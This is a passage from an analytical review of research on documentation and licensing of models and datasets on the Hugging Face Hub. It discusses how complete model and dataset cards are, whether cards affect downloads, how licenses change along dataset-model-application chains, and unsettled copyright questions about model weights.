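Almost all of these figures measure whether information is present. Chen and colleagues checked accuracy for one field, the base model, and found 97% of the entries correct. Other fields may well be less reliable. An uploader knows which model they started from and has little reason to misstate it, whereas performance figures help promote the model. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that found performance claims on the Hub were often missing or overstated.

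Researchers could check the benchmark scores in model cards by running the models on the same benchmarks, but only a minority of cards report any scores. Descriptions of limitations and intended uses have no single right answer, so people who know the model well would need to check them.

### Dataset cards

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, studied the 24,065 datasets on the Hub on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 (58.2%) had a card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty. Only 7,433 datasets (30.9% of the total) had any documentation, but these accounted for 95.0% of downloads.

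Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86.0% had content in all five sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. The program that checked the cards looked for the template's exact section titles, so it would count a thorough card with different headings as incomplete. The gap may also partly reflect who wrote the cards. The template includes a line thanking the GitHub user who added the dataset, which suggests that volunteers brought some well-known datasets to the Hub and documented them in the standard form.

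Popular dataset cards are detailed, but most of the text covers the dataset's description and structure. In the top 100 cards, the description takes up 36.2% of the text and the structure 33.6%, while the section on social impact, biases and limitations takes up 2.1%. That section is often missing, but it averages 98 words when included. About a third of all the cards have a section on how to use the dataset, which is not part of the template. Yang and colleagues suggest adding one to the template.

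The Hub now has about a million datasets, roughly forty times as many as in this study. The percentages are from early 2023 and could be quite different today.

### Do better cards bring more use?

In 2022, 42.8% of models on the Hub had a card, and these models received 90.5% of downloads. Cards may attract users, but it is just as possible that people document models more carefully when they are already popular, or that well-known organizations both write good cards and attract many downloads.

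Wu and colleagues studied the question in much more detail, using a snapshot taken on 28 February 2026. They kept 66,909 models that were at least six months old, took up at least 300 megabytes and had at least two likes. They compared the top 10% with the bottom 80% on 31 features, ranking the models first by downloads and then by likes.

The popular models had longer cards, with a median of 451 words against 234, and more code examples and links to papers and GitHub. To measure the size of such differences, the study uses Cliff's delta:

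δ = P(popular model has the longer card) − P(popular model has the shorter card)

Popular models tend to have longer cards, but card lengths in the two groups overlap a great deal. In a random pair of one popular and one unpopular model, the popular model has the longer card about 65% of the time (δ = 0.296). A classifier using 26 features ranked the popular model higher in 86% of such pairs, and card length contributed more to its accuracy than any other feature.

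The classifier did much worse when Wu and colleagues trained it on models from one type of publisher, such as companies, and tested it on models from another, such as universities. For downloads, its success rate fell by 17 percentage points on average. The signs of popularity therefore depend partly on who publishes the model, and the features do not include the publisher's reputation. The choice of models also limits the comparison, because requiring two likes removed 93% of the models that had passed the other filters. Even the "unpopular" models had therefore already attracted some attention. Wu and colleagues say their results do not establish cause, but they still recommend longer cards with working code.

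An experiment can do better, and Liang and colleagues ran a small one in November 2022. They picked 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, who was also one of the paper's authors, wrote a new card for each. This took about 40 minutes per model and produced cards of nearly 600 words on average. The team then compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models whose cards it left alone:

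effect = change in models given a card − change in comparison models

Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general rise in traffic. The difference is the effect of the cards, provided that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Downloads of the 16 models that got cards in the week of 14 November rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. A larger batch of 26 models that got cards a week earlier showed no effect, with downloads rising by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in its own comparison group.

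Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but this is unconvincing because the holiday, on 24 November that year, fell within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too. Chance would also seldom produce such a wide gap between the batches, so they probably differed in something other than the cards. Downloads rose by about 12% on average across all 42 models, but nearly all of the increase came from the 16 in the later batch.

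The experiment therefore leaves open whether cards increase downloads. Liang and colleagues call for larger randomized studies. These would need to run for longer than three weeks and account for the many downloads made by scripts, which do not read cards. Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a limitations section is useful, because a user who learns from it that a model is unsuitable will not download the model.

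## Do license terms survive when models and datasets are reused?

Users look to the license field to learn what they may do with a model. If a work has no license, copyright law by default leaves the rights to copy, alter and share it with the owner. Laufer and colleagues counted 162 different license labels on the Hub. The main types are:

- Permissive licenses, such as MIT, allow almost any use, including in commercial products, as long as copies keep the license text and copyright notice.
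- Copyleft licenses, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), require anyone who distributes a modified version to use the same license and make the source code available.
- Share-alike licenses, such as Creative Commons BY-SA, require adapted versions to have the same or a compatible license, but not the release of source code.
- Non-commercial licenses, such as Creative Commons BY-NC, allow people to share and adapt a work but not to use it commercially.
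- AI-specific licenses, such as OpenRAIL-M, forbid certain uses. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares a model under BigCode's version of this license, modified or not, must pass on the same or similar restrictions.

RedMonk, a software analyst firm, scanned about 2.9 million models for *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) and found no license on almost 70% of them. The share is under 30% in the two samples of more popular models described earlier. Among licensed models, the permissive Apache-2.0 is the most common license, used by about 2.5 times as many models as MIT.

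### Do derived models keep their parent's license?

Laufer and colleagues compared the license labels of parents and children in 320,065 pairs. The labels differ in 14.98% of the pairs, or about 48,000. They then ranked the twenty most common licenses in the order that best fits the direction of these changes, as they did for tasks. Licenses for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models come early in the order, along with some OpenRAIL licenses, while Apache-2.0 and most Creative Commons licenses come later.

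The Gemma license has restrictions that can get lost in reuse. Anyone who passes on a Gemma model, or a model derived from one, must give the recipient a copy of the agreement, which forbids uses such as making pornography. Derived models labeled with a different license are most often labeled Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which forbids those uses. A user who reads only the label would not know about the restrictions.

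Not every change loosens the terms. Laufer and colleagues report that 84% of changes follow their ordering of licenses, but a change can follow it by going from MIT to Apache-2.0, which is about as permissive, or from Apache-2.0 to the GPL, which is stricter. They do not report how many of the 48,000 changes dropped a restriction. They also mistakenly call CC BY-NC a copyleft license. It forbids commercial use but does not require adapted versions to have the same license.

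The study compared only labels, so a changed label does not prove that anyone broke a license. For example, an uploader could label a Gemma derivative MIT and still include the Gemma agreement as a file. An adapter contains only new weights, so its maker may be freer to choose its license, although users still need the base model under its own terms. A later version of the paper's abstract says the changes often violate the parent's terms, but the comparison did not test this. RedMonk is stricter about labels and argues that an Apache-2.0 label on a model trained using Llama is invalid because nobody can grant rights they do not have.

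### What happens between the dataset and the application?

Licenses can also change when someone trains a model on a dataset or builds an application on a model. *They've Stolen My GPL-Licensed Model!* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of MixLoRA, which has an Apache-2.0 license. Its makers fine-tuned it from Llama 2, which has Meta's own license, on a dataset limited to non-commercial use.

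*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study from Queen's University in Canada, measures how common such changes are. The researchers took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub for Python files that mention them. They parsed each file to check that the code loads the model and does not just name it in a comment. Their program LicenseRec then checked each pair of licenses against a compatibility table. They built the table by adding Creative Commons' rules and their own reading of the AI-specific licenses to an existing table for software.

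LicenseRec found a conflict in 128,568 of 362,424 links between a model and an application, or 35.5%. The paper describes these as cases where the application drops restrictive clauses. It also gives the rates under two other compatibility tables:

| Step | LicenseRec | European Union's table | Table from an earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
| Model to application | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
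| Dataset to application | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

Most of the difference at the second step comes from one rule, which counts a conflict when a model with an AI-specific license is used in an application with a permissive one. This rule accounts for 109,214 of the conflicts, and without them the rate would be 5.3%. Jewitt and colleagues argue that the other tables overlook AI-specific licenses. This criticism is fair because those tables were designed for ordinary software.

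These applications may not be breaking the licenses. Code that loads a model by name typically downloads the weights from the Hub when it runs, so the application's repository need not contain them. An MIT license on that repository covers the application's code and does not relicense the model. A license like BigCode's requires only people who share the model to pass on its restrictions. The audit did not check which applications include the weights, so 35.5% is better read as the share of links where a user could miss a restriction than as a rate of violations.

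LicenseRec could suggest a compatible license for the application in 86.4% of the conflicts. It cannot help someone who wants to sell a product built on a non-commercial model, because no choice of license for the product removes that restriction.

An independent audit, *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found license conflicts in 52% of 68,778 chains, but its rules are too strict for this to be a useful estimate. It counts missing licenses as conflicts, and these account for about 62% of the conflicts between applications and models. Another 23% are combinations of MIT and Apache-2.0 code, which programmers routinely combine by keeping the notices of both.

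The same team also reported 60 conflicts to the developers. Eleven developers confirmed the problem, nine denied it and forty had not replied. Six of the confirmed cases were MIT-licensed applications using models with AI-specific licenses, so at least some developers accept that this combination is a problem. None of the confirmed cases was a conflict between MIT and Apache-2.0. The team chose popular, active projects with problems that looked fixable, so the replies do not show how many of the other conflicts are real.

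### Which obligations survive the whole chain?

In July 2026 the Queen's group published *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), which traces 232,270 complete chains of one dataset, one model trained on it and one application that uses the model. In 62.3% of these chains, at least one of the three has no declared license. The group counts the label "other" as no license, although some uploaders use it for custom terms. RedMonk mentions Kimi and Mistral models with a modified MIT license that typically have this label.

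The 62.3% also includes chains where only the application lacks a license. The study focuses mainly on "license laundering", its term for when a work without clear rights is followed in the chain by one with a definite license label. This happened in 91,067 chains, or 39.2%.

The study's main example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small text model labeled Apache-2.0 and used by 1,656 applications. Its card lists 21 training datasets. Nine have no declared license and three have share-alike terms, but the Apache-2.0 label doesn't indicate either fact.

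A single model can also greatly affect the totals. The model in this example has 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, so it can produce 21 × 1,656 = 34,776 chains, or 15% of all the chains in the study. Its nine unlicensed datasets alone can account for 14,904 chains, though the study's filters may have removed some of them. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how often the maker of a typical model ignores a license. Jewitt and colleagues found a similar concentration among datasets, with the top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounting for 89.5% of the cases where an unlicensed dataset leads to a licensed model. Clear terms for a few datasets, such as the image collection ImageNet-1K, would therefore resolve a large share of the chains.

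For the 87,639 chains in which all three parts have a recognized license, the study measures how often the type of license stays the same from dataset to application. Permissive licenses survive in 95.1% of cases. Share-alike licenses survive in 4.7% (739 of 15,678 chains), and every other type that restricts use or reuse is below 7%. AI-specific and copyleft licenses tend to disappear at different steps:

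| License type | Kept from dataset to model | Kept from model to application |
|---|---|---|
| AI-specific | 55.8% | 4.2% |
| Copyleft | 0.9% | 39.0% |

StarCoder, a code-writing model, has an AI-specific license, but 314 of the 321 applications that use it and have a known license do not have an AI-specific one.

The high survival rate of permissive licenses does not show that developers respect them, because about 91% of the licenses found in applications in the group's 2025 audit were permissive. If developers chose a license without looking at the model or dataset, a permissive license would still survive about nine times in ten, and a share-alike license almost never would. The actual results are close to that. Copyleft is an exception at the second step, where its 39.0% survival rate is far above its 6% share of application licenses. Developers may be following the model's license there,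 or people who prefer the GPL may also prefer models that use it.

All chain studies depend on uploaders naming their training data. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found named training data for only 7.1% of models (136,890 of 1,922,385). The July 2026 study covers 5,556 mostly popular models, or about 0.3% of the 1.9 million total. Uploaders who disclose their data may be more careful about licenses than the rest, or they may only look worse because outsiders can check their models. Nobody can tell which, because the other models can't be traced to their training data.

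### Are the datasets' own labels right?

A dataset's license label can be invalid before anyone reuses the data, because the person who uploaded the dataset may not own its contents. For example, the Books3 dataset circulated with an MIT label but contained 196,640 books from a pirate library. Jewitt and colleagues describe how a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023.

Less extreme licensing errors are common. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their sources. *Unsettled Law* (2024) describes an investigation of similar size, probably the same one, in which about 70% of datasets either had no specified license or were labeled with a more permissive one than their creators intended.

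Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, automated this kind of tracing at LG AI Research. Their program searches the web for everything that went into a dataset, including other datasets, websites and AI models that generated text. It gives each source a score from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) on criteria such as the right to modify the data. The score for the whole dataset uses the worst result on each criterion:

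score = Σ w_c × min R_c(d)

Here R_c(d) is the score of source d on criterion c, w_c is the weight of that criterion, and the minimum covers the dataset itself and all its sources. Judged by their own licenses alone, 2,852 datasets looked suitable for commercial use. Only 605 (21%) still did after their sources were traced.

The method takes the worst score, so one risky source is enough to fail a dataset. UltraFeedback, for example, has an MIT license, but the program rates it unsuitable even for internal use because its sources include web pages and text from GPT-4. The 21% thus depends heavily on treating web text without a license as a serious legal risk, a question courts are still deciding. However, the program missed nearly 19% of sources in a test against known answers. Finding more sources can only lower a dataset's score, so the true number of suitable datasets under the same rules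 is probably below 605.

### Does a dataset's license bind a model trained on it?

The three share-alike datasets used to train all-MiniLM-L6-v2 are a problem only if their terms extend to the model. Some developers assume that such terms do extend to models. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024) warns that a single dataset with a restrictive license can limit how developers may license every model trained on it.

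Under copyright law, a license condition matters only to someone who needs the license. Training involves copying the data, which requires permission unless an exception applies, such as fair use in the United States. American courts have reached different results on fair use. *Permissive-Washing* contrasts Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, where the court rejected the defense, with Kadrey v. Meta, where Meta won partial judgment on it. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Where training is fair use, a developer can train without the dataset's license, so its share-alike clause would have little force against the model under copyright law. Someone who agreed to the terms as a contract could still be bound by them.

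Even if training is lawful, sharing the weights might still require permission, because they might count as a copy or adaptation of the data. *GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model*, a post on the Open Source Initiative's forum, makes this argument with a deliberately extreme example. Its author trained a model on the Linux kernel's GPL-licensed source code and released the weights under the MIT license. He or she calls the model a compressed version of the kernel and asks whether compression can remove a license.

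Ordinary models memorize some of their training data, though much less. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (2023) reports that OpenAI's Codex models, when given the opening lines of functions from the Linux kernel, produced code that overlapped substantially with the original. This is good evidence that a model can reproduce protected passages, but weaker evidence that the weights as a whole are an adaptation of everything in the training set.

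In *Please review revised ModelGo licenses*, a discussion on an Open Source Initiative mailing list, Chestek (2025) doubts that copyleft can work for models, especially when people use one model's output to train another. A reply in the discussion argues that copyleft stops applying once a work has changed so much that it no longer counts as derived from the original. It adds that a model, unlike a program, does not break down easily into parts.

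It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, a model's license may bind only people who have agreed to it. In *Current Model Licensing Practices are Dragging Us into a Quagmire*, however, Duan, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that reusing a model can violate its license and that the violation can spread to later models. Their slides for the paper list the uncertain copyright status of models as a reason others give for ignoring model licenses. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that there is no consensus on whether standard open-source licenses can govern weights.

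Software licenses can also leave gaps when people apply them to models. The GPL's main obligations apply when someone distributes a copy. Duan and colleagues point out that a company could therefore modify a GPL-licensed model, offer it as an online service and keep its version secret without breaking the license.

A license change between a dataset and a model trained on it is therefore weak evidence of a violation. A change between a model and its fine-tune is stronger evidence, because the fine-tune is an altered copy of the original model's weights. But this also assumes that weights can be copyrighted or that the uploader agreed to the license.

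### Is a label enough without the license text?

Permissive licenses have conditions too, mainly that copies include the license text and copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing*, the Queen's group's audit from February 2026, checked whether these are there to copy. It covers 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all have an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. The group searched the files for at least 90% of the license text and for a notice naming a copyright holder:

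| | Number checked | License text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The contrast probably has more to do with the sites than with their users. Programmers on GitHub usually add a separate license file, while uploaders on the Hub fill in a field in the card. Well-known organizations do no better than others. Of 462 datasets and models from fifteen of the most followed verified organizations, only seven had both the license text and a notice.

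The audit also checked whether downstream models and applications kept the few complete notices. Models kept the dataset's notice in 16 of 58 cases (28%), and applications kept the model's notice in 121 of 2,104 (5.75%). With only 58 cases, the first figure could easily be off by 12 points. Neither figure measures violations, because an application that only downloads a model by name may have no duty to include its notice, and a model trained on a dataset may have no such duty either, unless the weights count as a copy of the data.

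*Permissive-Washing* argues that when the license text or notice is missing, reuse may fall outside the license and leave the user without permission. Courts do enforce the conditions of open-source licenses, and the paper cites Jacobsen v. Katzer in the United States and Entr'Ouvert v. Orange (2024), in which a French appeal court awarded substantial damages for GPL violations. But the defendants in those cases had failed to follow a license that came with the software, whereas on the Hub the owner has often left out the license text.

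An owner who labels its own model Apache-2.0 has told the public which terms apply, so it would probably struggle to sue someone for relying on that label or for failing to copy a notice it never included. The paper cites no case in which an owner has tried. The missing notice is a bigger problem when the uploader is not the owner, as with many quantized copies and re-uploaded datasets. The uploader may have had no right to choose the label, and the files do not show whom to ask.
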